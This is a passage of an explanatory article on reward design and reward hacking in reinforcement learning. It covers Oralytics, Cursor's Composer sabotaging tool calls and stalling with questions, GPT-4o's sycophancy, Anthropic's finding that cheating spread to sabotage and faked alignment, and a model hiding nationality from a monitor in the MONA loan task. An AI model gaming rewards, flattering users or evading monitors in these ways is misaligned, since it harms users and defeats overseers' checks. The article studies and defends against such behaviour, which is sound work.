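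| Policy | Extra problems solved per week | Serious complaints per week |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 400 | 2 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 10 |
| Fast | 1,400 | 30 |

With a weighted sum, the reward is B − wH, where B is the benefit, H is the harm, and w is the number of solved problems that the firm would give up to avoid one serious complaint. The moderate policy is best for any weight between 20 and 75, the fast policy for lower weights, and the cautious policy for higher ones. The firm needs to know whether its own weight is closer to 20 or 75, but it doesn't need a precise value here.

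With a constraint, the firm sets a limit c and asks for the largest average benefit with average harm no greater than c. The usual way to solve such a problem is to form the Lagrangian,

L = B − λ(H − c)

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. The agent chooses its policy to make L large, while a second, slower process adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − c))

Here η is a small step size. λ rises when harm exceeds the cap, which makes the agent more cautious, and falls when harm is below the cap. At any moment, the agent maximises a weighted sum with weight λ, because the term λc doesn't depend on its actions. But instead of people choosing the weight directly, the algorithm finds it from the cap they choose.

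With a cap of 12 complaints, the best solution is to use the moderate policy 90% of the time and the fast one 10%. Average harm is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12, and the average benefit is 1,040. The multiplier settles around 20, where the moderate and fast policies are equally good (1,000 − 200 and 1,400 − 600 are both 800). The multiplier is also the rate at which the benefit rises as the cap is raised, so allowing one more complaint a week would let the firm solve 20 more problems.

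A weighted sum doesn't limit total harm. If the firm's customer base changes and every policy solves twice as many problems, an agent with a weight of 30 switches from the moderate policy to the fast one. Serious complaints triple, even though the weight is the same and nobody at the firm has decided to tolerate more of them.

A cap has the opposite weakness, because harm within the cap doesn't lower the reward. An agent with a cap of 10 complaints will choose a policy that solves 1,001 problems with ten complaints over one that solves 1,000 with none. A cap on the average also permits nine weeks without complaints followed by one with a hundred, or a policy that concentrates all the complaints in one group of customers. Nor does a cap protect against late recording. If only a third of complaints are recorded in time, the fast policy's 30 complaints are counted as 10, and it meets the cap.

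The firm should therefore check how much harm its weights lead to, or how large a penalty its cap implies. Neither method prevents harm during learning, since the multiplier rises only after complaints exceed the cap. If the firm can't accept an outcome even once, it should rule out the actions that lead to it, as Microsoft did with its rule that a customer who asks for a human gets one.

### Bonuses for progress

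An agent that receives its reward only after a long rollout gets little guidance along the way. Engineers often add bonuses for intermediate steps, which is known as reward shaping, but a careless bonus can change what the agent learns to do. Suppose they add 3.6 whenever the agent widens a release from nobody to 10% of users. The agent can widen, withdraw and widen again, collecting 3.6 every second week. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating this forever, a simple case of reward hacking, is worth about 19, even though the agent never completes a release.

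Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by taking the bonus back when the agent retreats. The engineers give each state s a potential Φ(s), which is their guess at how promising the state is. On every move from a state s to a state s′, they add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Suppose the potentials are 0 for a held version, 4 at 10% exposure and 10 at full release, and γ is 0.9. Widening to 10% earns 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6. Withdrawing the next week costs 4, which is 3.6 after discounting, so the loop earns nothing.

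The same cancellation happens on every path. When the discounted bonuses are added up over T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, the first part approaches zero. The second part depends only on where the agent started, so it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also showed that a bonus of any other form changes the optimal policy in some decision processes.

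The guarantee holds only if the discount factor in the bonus is the one the agent uses, the potential is a fixed function of the state alone, and the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears. In a process that continues indefinitely, the term disappears if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the process ends, engineers have to set the potential of every final state to zero. If they forget, and the agent's record ends after two weeks, just as the version reaches full release, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which outweighs an expected loss of 3.

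Even when these conditions hold, the theorem concerns the best policy, not the one an agent will have found after 52 decisions. Potentials can speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how well they are designed. Shaping also does not fix the underlying reward, so if late losses make releasing look worth +5, an agent will still learn to release even with perfectly designed potentials.

Potential-based shaping has no effect on a bandit algorithm. A bandit optimizes only immediate reward, so its discount factor is zero and the shaping bonus reduces to −Φ(s), which is the same for every action. A team that wants a bandit to account for later consequences has to change the reward so that a different action earns the most immediate reward.

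### Oralytics: a reward with a cost for nagging

The designers of Oralytics, a smartphone app that encourages people to brush their teeth, did this deliberately. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built its reward. Twice a day, an hour before the user normally brushes, the algorithm decides whether to send an encouraging message. A toothbrush with sensors then records the user's brushing. Each person takes part for 70 days, or 140 decisions.

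The team wanted healthy brushing, and worked with dental and behavioural scientists to define a measure of its quality:

Q = min(B − P, 180)

B is the number of seconds spent brushing and P is the number spent pressing too hard. Someone who brushes for 150 seconds and presses too hard for 20 of them scores 130. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and the score is limited to 180 so that encouraging people to brush for much longer doesn't increase it. The team also considered including how evenly people brush the different parts of the mouth, but decided against it because the sensor needs a Bluetooth connection and the user has to stand close to the docking station. In a pilot study, the sensor supplied this information for only about 82% of sessions.

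Messages can help tonight and still do harm later, because people who get too many start to ignore them. An algorithm for a full Markov decision process could in principle learn this effect. The team expected about 72 users and very noisy data, too little for so many unknowns, and chose a contextual bandit that shares one model across all users. They then added the later effect by hand, by subtracting a cost from the reward:

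R = Q − C

If the algorithm sends no message, C is zero. If it sends one,

C = ξ₁ · 1[B̄ > b] · 1[Ā > a₁] + ξ₂ · 1[Ā > a₂]

Each expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the last 14 decision times, about a week, and Ā is the share of those times at which the user got a message. Both averages give more weight to recent decision times, with the latest counting for about 11% and the oldest for about 4%. The thresholds are b = 111 seconds, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.8. The value of b is the median brushing time in an earlier study, with times over 120 seconds counted as 120.

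The first part of the cost applies to people who already brush well and have had a message more than about half the time. The second applies to anyone who has had one more than about 80% of the time. The planned weights, ξ₁ and ξ₂, were both 100, which gives these costs for one more message:

| Recent brushing quality | Messages at 40% of recent times | At 60% | At 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0 | 0 | 100 |
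| 120 seconds | 0 | 100 | 200 |

These penalties are large. A message with a penalty of 100 is worth sending only if it adds more than 100 seconds to the next brushing session on average. Someone who already averages 120 seconds can gain only about 60 before reaching the limit of 180, so the penalty almost rules out further messages until their average falls.

Trella and colleagues derive the cost from the rule for an optimal decision in a full Markov decision process. It is best to send a message when

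E[Q | send] − E[Q | don't send] > η(s)

where η(s) is the discounted future value that the message destroys, meaning the expected value of the next state without the message minus its value with it. An ordinary bandit acts as if η(s) were zero. Suppose a message adds 15 seconds tonight but costs 20 seconds over the following weeks. The bandit sends it, and the optimal policy doesn't. With C = 20 in the reward, the bandit compares 15 with 20 and makes the right choice.

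The algorithm never learns C from the data, which is why the method works with so few users, but this also means it can't correct C if the designers are wrong about when people tire of messages. The algorithm learns the combined reward through a linear model, which can only approximate a cost that jumps from 0 to 100 at a threshold, so it will also apply some of the penalty to situations just below the threshold. Gazi and colleagues report that designers often choose a reward model they know to be too simple because it needs less data and explores more steadily. They warn that an algorithm with such a model may not settle on stable choices and may choose differently when the same study is run again.

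### Choosing the two weights

The team chose the weights by simulating the study, using 2,188 brushing records from 13 people who had used the same sensors. For each person they fitted a model with two parts, one for whether the person brushes at all and one for how well. They needed the first part because 48% of the sessions had no brushing.

None of the 13 had received messages, so the team had to assume how much a message would help. They gave each simulated user a different effect, comparable in size to that of factors like the time of day. They also assumed that a message never makes the next session worse. To represent fatigue, they multiplied a user's response to messages by a factor E whenever the user met either of the conditions in the cost formula. A week later, the response shrank further if the user still met a condition and recovered fully if not. They tried E = 0.8 for mild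 fatigue, 0.5 for moderate fatigue, and 0 for users who stop responding.

Each simulated study had 72 users, with four joining every week. The team ran 100 studies for each pair of weights at each level of fatigue. They judged the results by total brushing quality Q and left out the cost term C, since it exists only to help the algorithm learn. They looked at the average across users and the 25th percentile, the level that a quarter of users fall below. A reward can raise the average by helping people who already brush regularly while doing little for those who seldom brush.

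Setting both weights to zero gave the worst result in all six comparisons (three levels of fatigue, each judged in two ways). An algorithm trained directly on brushing quality therefore produced worse brushing than one trained on a deliberately different reward. Higher weights did better when fatigue was stronger. For the 25th percentile, the best value of ξ₁ was zero. Trella and colleagues explain that these users rarely brushed well enough for that part of the cost to apply. Since all users share one linear model, a penalty meant for good brushers may also have reduced the messages sent to everyone else.

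No pair of weights was best everywhere, so the team chose 100 and 100 as a compromise. They gave priority to the environments they considered most important and to comparisons where the choice of weights made a large difference. They described the values as provisional and said they would reconsider them as more brushing data came in.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the cost formula than the six comparisons suggest. Simulated users tire of messages at exactly the thresholds in the formula, so a penalty at those thresholds was likely to help. The test shows that the bandit can use the cost if the designers are right about fatigue, but not that real people tire at 50% or 80%. All three environments also included fatigue, and without it a cost of zero might well have won. A stricter test would let the simulated users tire at other thresholds, or after a set number of weeks regardless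 of how many messages they had received.

*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) describes the design of a similar algorithm for an app to reduce cannabis use and includes a wider range of simulated conditions. These vary in whether messages have a small or large effect and whether they work better in the morning or the evening. In several versions, the effect declines steadily to zero by the end of the study, whatever the algorithm does.

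The customer-service firm could test its release reward in the same way. It would simulate versions with different fault rates, such as 1%, 8% and 10%, delay the recorded losses by different amounts, and let an agent learn from the rewards it would have received at the time. Then it would score the agent by the full losses, both for the average customer and for the worst-served quarter of customers. This simulation would reveal the error of +5 before the firm used the reward in deployment, but it couldn't reveal a harm that nobody had thought to list.

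### Keeping the reward apart from the goal

The Oralytics team used R to train the algorithm and Q to judge it. They kept this separation in the clinical trial that followed, which Trella, Zhang and colleagues report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). According to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the trial's main analysis concerns brushing quality, so the software stored all the sensor data behind the reward as well as the reward itself.

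In *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) say that teams developing such algorithms often confuse the algorithm's reward with the behaviour they want to change. Their example is LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. When the phone detects that a participant has arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, an algorithm decides whether to send a notification.

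The team wanted participants to choose food with less salt, but a phone can't detect what someone buys or orders. Asking people each time would have burdened them, many would not have answered, and the answers might have been wrong. Laboratory tests of salt intake couldn't provide a result soon after each visit. The team therefore set the reward to 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise, reasoning that someone who opens it in a restaurant is probably looking for a dish with less salt. A shorter window would miss people who take a while to look at their phones, and a longer one would count people who opened the app for some other reason.

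Gonzalez and colleagues also say when they expect this reward to stop working. In the first few months, choosing low-salt food isn't yet a habit, and opening the app is a reasonable sign that someone is thinking about it. By the last month, a participant who has learned what to order may no longer need the app. If so, the treatment has succeeded, but the reward is 0, and the algorithm may send fewer reminders than it should. The team accepted this because people tire of notifications anyway. They plan to examine, after the trial, how well the reward matched the behaviour. The trial measures success by salt intake and compares participants randomly assigned to the app with or without notifications. A poor reward can therefore make the notifications less effective, but it can't make them look better than they are.

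The customer-service firm could run into the same problem. If its assistant explains things well, customers learn to solve small problems themselves and stop asking, so an assistant rewarded for the number of problems it solves would lose reward by teaching them. The firm could still use the "yes, solved" click for daily training because it arrives quickly. But it should judge each version on something the training doesn't use, such as whether a random sample of customers still have the same problem a month later. If clicks rise from one version to the next but that measure doesn't improve, the firm should change the reward before it trains another version.

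## How agents game the reward, and how it shows

### Two shortcuts in a coding model

When a reward only approximates what a firm wants, a learning algorithm may find behaviour that scores well but isn't what the firm wants. Cursor has described two such cases in Composer, the coding model that it retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each version learns from billions of tokens (short pieces of text) and must pass a set of tests before release.

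Cursor reports that this process improved Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups of users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and it gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer does much of its work through tool calls, which are formatted requests to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to send an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not result in a negative reward.

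To see how much this can distort the reward, suppose users set 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, and the model can solve 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Each solved task earns 1 and each failed task earns −1.

| | Model attempts every task | Model breaks the call on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 69 | 63 |
| Tasks in the training data | 100 | 70 |
| Average recorded reward | 0.38 | 0.80 |
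| Average reward if broken calls count as failures | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The model solves six fewer tasks, but its recorded reward more than doubles. Broken calls can become more common even if the algorithm doesn't reward them. Each failed attempt at a hard task makes further attempts less likely and other responses more likely, including broken calls, which training never discourages.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. With the table's rewards, a broken call then earns −1, while an attempt at a hard task earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model gets a higher reward by trying.

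The other shortcut was harder to remove because the behaviour is sometimes right. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, so code that it doesn't write can't count against it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward made asking always worthwhile. The editing rate would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward to stabilise it.

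A penalty for asking questions has to be set carefully. If an edit gets a reward of 1 when the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, and a question gets 0, the model does better on average by asking whenever the chance that the user will keep its edit is below 50%. A penalty of 0.2 per question lowers that threshold to 40%. A penalty of 1 lowers it to zero, so the model edits even when it can't tell what the user wants.

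*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed reward and those that exploit gaps in the environment around it, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The needless questions came from a flawed reward, so Cursor had to change the reward. The broken calls came from a gap in how Cursor collected its data, and repairing the data pipeline was enough to stop them.

### What users notice

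Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are less likely to succeed when the reward comes from real users. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code will object, and each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but it depends on the user noticing the harm and the reward recording the user's reaction. A programmer may accept a function with a security flaw and discover the flaw months later, too late for Composer, whose feedback arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues are right that raising a reward that truly captures what users want must lead to a better model, but reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

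Cursor's two cases do little to support the claim. Its staff caught the needless questions by monitoring the model, and the company doesn't say how it found the broken calls. Its A/B figures might not have shown either problem. In the table above, avoiding hard tasks raises the success rate among recorded tasks from 69% to 90%. If Cursor measures kept edits as a share of all edits, a model that avoids difficult edits will improve that figure too. The number of tasks completed per user would be harder to raise by avoiding work.

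In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users liked this behaviour even though it was harmful.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

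A hypothetical example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer has the higher weighted average as long as user approval has less than a third of the weight. Now suppose user approval starts with no weight, and three changes each move 12% of the total weight to it from the main reward. Testing any one or two of the changes would reveal no problem, because even with two, the honest answer still wins by 7.28 to 6.72. With all three, user approval has 36% of the weight and the flattering answer wins by 7.08 to 6.92.

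OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test could miss the same problems as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full rollback on Monday.

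*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also affect what a model does outside the task. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it in coding environments from the company's real training runs. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. In separate tests, it also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage code, although it had not been trained to do any of this. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but it still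 misbehaved when using tools to do tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

The researchers supplied the cheats, so the experiment shows that the problem can spread this way but not how often it would. The cause of misbehaviour in a real system can also be hard to establish. In four incidents, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found no single root cause in training for the biased reasoning behind the most serious incident, and its audits before release had given no warning.

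### Why almost any proxy can be gamed

A better reward would have prevented both of Cursor's hacks, which raises the question of whether a firm could write one that nobody can hack. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a precise definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy reward and J₂(π) its expected return under the true one. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

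J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true return. The following table applies this to the customer-service assistant.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always send a standard reply | 0 | 0 |
| Always offer a voucher | 9 | 5 |
| Always solve the problem | 10 | 10 |
| Solve the problem 60% of the time, otherwise send a standard reply | 6 | 6 |

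The proxy ranks the first three policies correctly, so a firm that compared only those three would conclude that its reward was safe. But a learning algorithm can also arrive at policies that choose at random, like the one in the last row. Switching from that policy to vouchers raises the proxy from 6 to 9 but lowers the true value from 6 to 5. The only way to rule out every such reversal is to give vouchers a proxy reward of 5, which makes the proxy identical to the true value.

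Skalse and colleagues prove that the same holds in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by the expected number of times the policy collects it, with later visits discounted. Mixing policies therefore averages their returns, as it does in the table. If the agent may use any randomized policy, a proxy that can't be hacked must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return (unless all policies also have the same true return). This remains true if the agent may use only policies that are close to the best, or only those that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

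If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, there is always some proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward and still can't be hacked. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes no random choices and cleans three equally important rooms. A reward that leaves out one room is safe, but a reward for the attic alone is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms. The firm could use this result by having an algorithm choose among a few release rules that people have compared in advance, instead of searching through every possible policy.

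The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reward as hackable if a harmful switch between policies is possible, even though training may never find that switch. It also counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true value, which are less worrying because an algorithm that maximises the proxy is unlikely to settle on them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower result, that a repaired proxy isn't hackable when the only policies compared are its own best policy and a trusted reference policy. This comparison is close to the one a firm with a working system needs to make when deciding whether training will leave it worse off.

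*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that a trusted "base policy" produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy achieves a lower true return than the base policy. In one of the paper's examples, a designer wants to shorten commutes and rewards the average speed of traffic. With ordinary drivers, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But an algorithm that controlled some of the cars used them to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while drivers on the ramps never reached their destinations.

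Even a strong correlation between proxy and true value can break down when an algorithm maximises the proxy. Suppose the current assistant sends a standard reply in 49% of conversations, solves the problem in 50%, and falsely promises a refund in 1%. The false promise has a proxy reward of 12, because customers are delighted, and a true value of −10. With the other values from the table, the correlation is 0.91, but an algorithm that maximises the proxy will falsely promise a refund every time, and the average true value will fall from 4.9 to −10.

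### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising a policy for moving away from the base policy, and they measure the distance by comparing the two policies' occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ is the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of μ_new / μ_base over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The assistant already solved the problem half the time, so a policy that always solves it doubles that frequency and has a divergence of 2 − 1 = 1. A policy that always promises a refund makes a rare behaviour 100 times as common, so its divergence is 100 − 1 = 99.

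Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true return:

change in true return / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ change in proxy return / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Here r is the correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and the two σ's are their standard deviations under the same policy. The bound works because the proxy consists of a part that moves with the true reward and a part unrelated to it. Under the base policy, the unrelated part averages out. A new policy can produce cases where that part is large more often, but its divergence from the base policy limits how much more often.

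| Measured in standard deviations | Always solve the problem | Always promise a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.97 | 1.37 |
| Penalty for divergence | 0.42 | 4.15 |
| Lower bound on the change in true value | +0.61 | −3.06 |
| Actual change in true value | +0.98 | −2.87 |

The false promise scores higher than solving the problem when there is no penalty. Adding the penalty reverses the order by a wide margin, even though the algorithm never learns the true value of either.

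Developers of language models already use a similar limit, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This measure grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so it is 0.7 for always solving the problem and 4.6 for always promising a refund, a much smaller gap than the one between 1 and 99. The usual version also compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, without accounting for which situations the policy leads to. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, Laidlaw and colleagues used a proxy that prioritized the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked much like the base policy, but the patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

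The table gives the true reward in three of their simulations, where numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with χ² limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with χ² limit on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
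| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Limiting occupancy prevented the collapse in all three simulations. It captured most of the possible gain in two of them, but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulation. For a chatbot that answers one message at a time, limiting actions and limiting occupancy are equivalent, because its answers don't affect later situations. The chatbot scored 16.94 with the χ² limit and 16.81 with the KL limit, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL limit.

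These results use the best penalty strength the researchers tried for each method. A firm that doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. The theory suggests setting it to σ_proxy√(1 − r²), but the firm would have to estimate r by having people check a sample of conversations. In the refund example, a sample of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of containing no false promises. If it contains none, the proxy and the true value match perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the formula sets the penalty to zero. Auditors should therefore look specifically for rare behaviour with a high reward.

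Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, instead limit the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. They found that this direction shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs, and that keeping updates within the directions seen in clean runs delayed shortcuts on mathematics problems. Even a delay could be useful to a firm that watches for shortcuts and stops training in time.

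### Checks outside the reward

More training on the same reward is unlikely to help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning didn't correct the failures caused by proxy rewards when language models were tested in small grid worlds built for safety research. A firm therefore needs a measure that the agent isn't trained on, as the Oralytics and LowSalt4Life teams had in their trials.

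Cursor builds its CursorBench benchmark from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark covers code quality and the model's behaviour as well as whether the code works, and the company updates it as users' habits change. Its engineers may not be typical users, though, and a held-out measure loses some of its independence each time the firm uses it to choose a version. If 20 versions are equally good and the measure has a standard error of two points, the best of them will appear almost four points better than average by chance. The firm should keep another measure that it consults only occasionally and never uses to choose between versions.

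Monitoring a model's habits can reveal problems that don't show up in its overall score. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. When Cursor sees such habits, it adds extra rewards for behaviour. The model can game each new reward too, so the monitoring has to continue.

An audit of missing data would have caught the broken tool calls. The firm lists every reason its software drops a record, counts the dropped records for each version, and has people examine a sample of them. It can also recompute the average reward twice, counting every dropped record first as a failure and then as a success. For the model that breaks calls on hard tasks, this gives a range of 0.26 to 0.86. The model that attempts everything scores 0.38, which falls within that range, so the recorded 0.80 is not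 evidence that the first model is better.

Records can drop out for reasons that seem purely technical. Some developers discard any training run in which the model exceeds the maximum length, so the model isn't penalized for running too long. The *Composer 2* report cites research in which this practice made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from it in small tests and kept the long runs in its data. An audit of this kind can examine only records that exist, so it misses customers who gave up before the conversation began.

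Teams can also search for exploits before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes how coding agents could pass tests by retrieving a leaked solution or downloading the corrected code. The team therefore used a "hack agent" to probe each training environment for weaknesses. It found many that the team had not seen during training and that the existing clean-up did not cover. A model that improves during training may find exploits the hack agent missed, so the team also audits the environments throughout training.

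Another AI model can examine the agent's responses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instructs one such monitor to score each response from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking, based on what the response does, regardless of the accompanying explanation. This is a sensible precaution, but if the score becomes part of the reward, the agent may learn to pass the monitor's check while still hacking.

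### Rewarding one step at a time

An agent that plans several steps ahead can use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. The customer-service assistant might first talk a customer into describing a simpler problem, then solve that problem and collect the "yes, solved" click. A reviewer who looked at either step alone might find nothing wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove the incentive for such plans. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, chooses the action that maximises

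r_immediate + r_approval

where r_approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The algorithm ignores all later rewards, as a bandit algorithm does. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. In the refund case, a reviewer would score the restated problem on whether it matches what the customer needs, and the later click would have no influence on how the assistant learns to restate problems.

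Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a language model write tests for a programming task and then write the program. It earned one reward for valid, correct tests and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both methods used the same rewards, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for passing.

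In another experiment, the model first rewrote made-up loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made each decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

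The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment in the loan task with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, hacking returned, because the model learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. This makes the method awkward for a company like Cursor, whose training relies on how users respond. Farquhar and colleagues also expect some loss of performance, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend MONA for current systems and advise better monitoring first.

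MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. Farquhar and colleagues give two examples, sycophancy and a program that stores the expected test answers. A broken tool call and a needless clarifying question are also single actions, so MONA probably wouldn't have prevented any of the three hacks at Cursor and OpenAI. MONA is more relevant to a release agent, which might learn to widen a release only when most complaints will arrive after the reward is computed.

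### Warning signs

Gaming often leaves traces in ordinary logs. In *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, Wheeler and Lofwall trained a small program to direct a coding model, using a hand-designed reward for intermediate steps. In all five runs, the system passed none of the held-out problems. Compared with a version trained on a reward that took costs into account, it chose to run tests 31% of the time instead of 8%, chose to stop 4% of the time instead of 19%, and averaged 14.5 steps instead of 5.2. Any of these differences would have given a team reason to investigate.

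Early success offers little reassurance. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Some of the following signs can also accompany a real improvement, so they are a reason to read a sample of conversations before the next release rather than proof of gaming.

- The reward rises while held-out outcomes stay flat or fall.
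- The share of missing or discarded records grows, or is higher for one version than another.
- The success rate rises while the number of completed tasks per user falls, which suggests that the agent is avoiding hard cases.
- A common action becomes rare, as editing would have in Composer, or a rare one becomes common.
- Conversations become much longer or shorter without better results.
- Most of the gain comes from one part of the reward, especially one that users can give in a second, such as a thumbs-up.
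- The score is higher than an honest policy could achieve, as in the loan experiment.
- The reward jumps after a long period of slow progress, and nobody can explain what the agent has learned.
- People who have spent time with the new version feel that something is off, even though every measure looks good.

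## Side effects and agents that change the conditions they learn from

### Harm that earns the agent nothing

Composer's broken tool calls and GPT-4o's flattery raised the reward, so training made them more common. A release can also do harm through side effects, which are changes in the world that neither raise nor lower the reward.

Suppose the customer-service firm rewards its release agent for solved problems minus confirmed complaints about the assistant. The agent releases an update to all 100,000 users on a Monday, and 3,000 of them ask for a human that day. The support staff can handle only 1,000 requests a day, so customers of the firm's other products also wait for hours, but their complaints don't lower the reward because they aren't about the assistant. The update also removes an export tool that a few hundred accountants use once a quarter. It converts every customer's saved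 records to a new format and deletes the originals, so withdrawing the update doesn't restore the originals.

One way to tell a side effect from reward hacking is to ask how much reward the agent would lose by avoiding the harm. An assistant that stops flattering people loses their approval, whereas a release agent could keep a copy of the old records and lose almost nothing. An agent can therefore often avoid side effects with little loss of reward, but it may still cause them for a tiny gain, such as a minute less of downtime. Side effects are also hard to spot in the reward figures, because a higher reward may reflect problems the assistant really solved.

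If the firm has thought of a harm, it can add a penalty for it to the reward, as the Oralytics team did for excessive messages. Researchers designed impact penalties for harms that nobody has thought of. These lower the reward when the agent changes the world too much.

### Counting what is no longer possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

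r − β × d(current state; baseline state)

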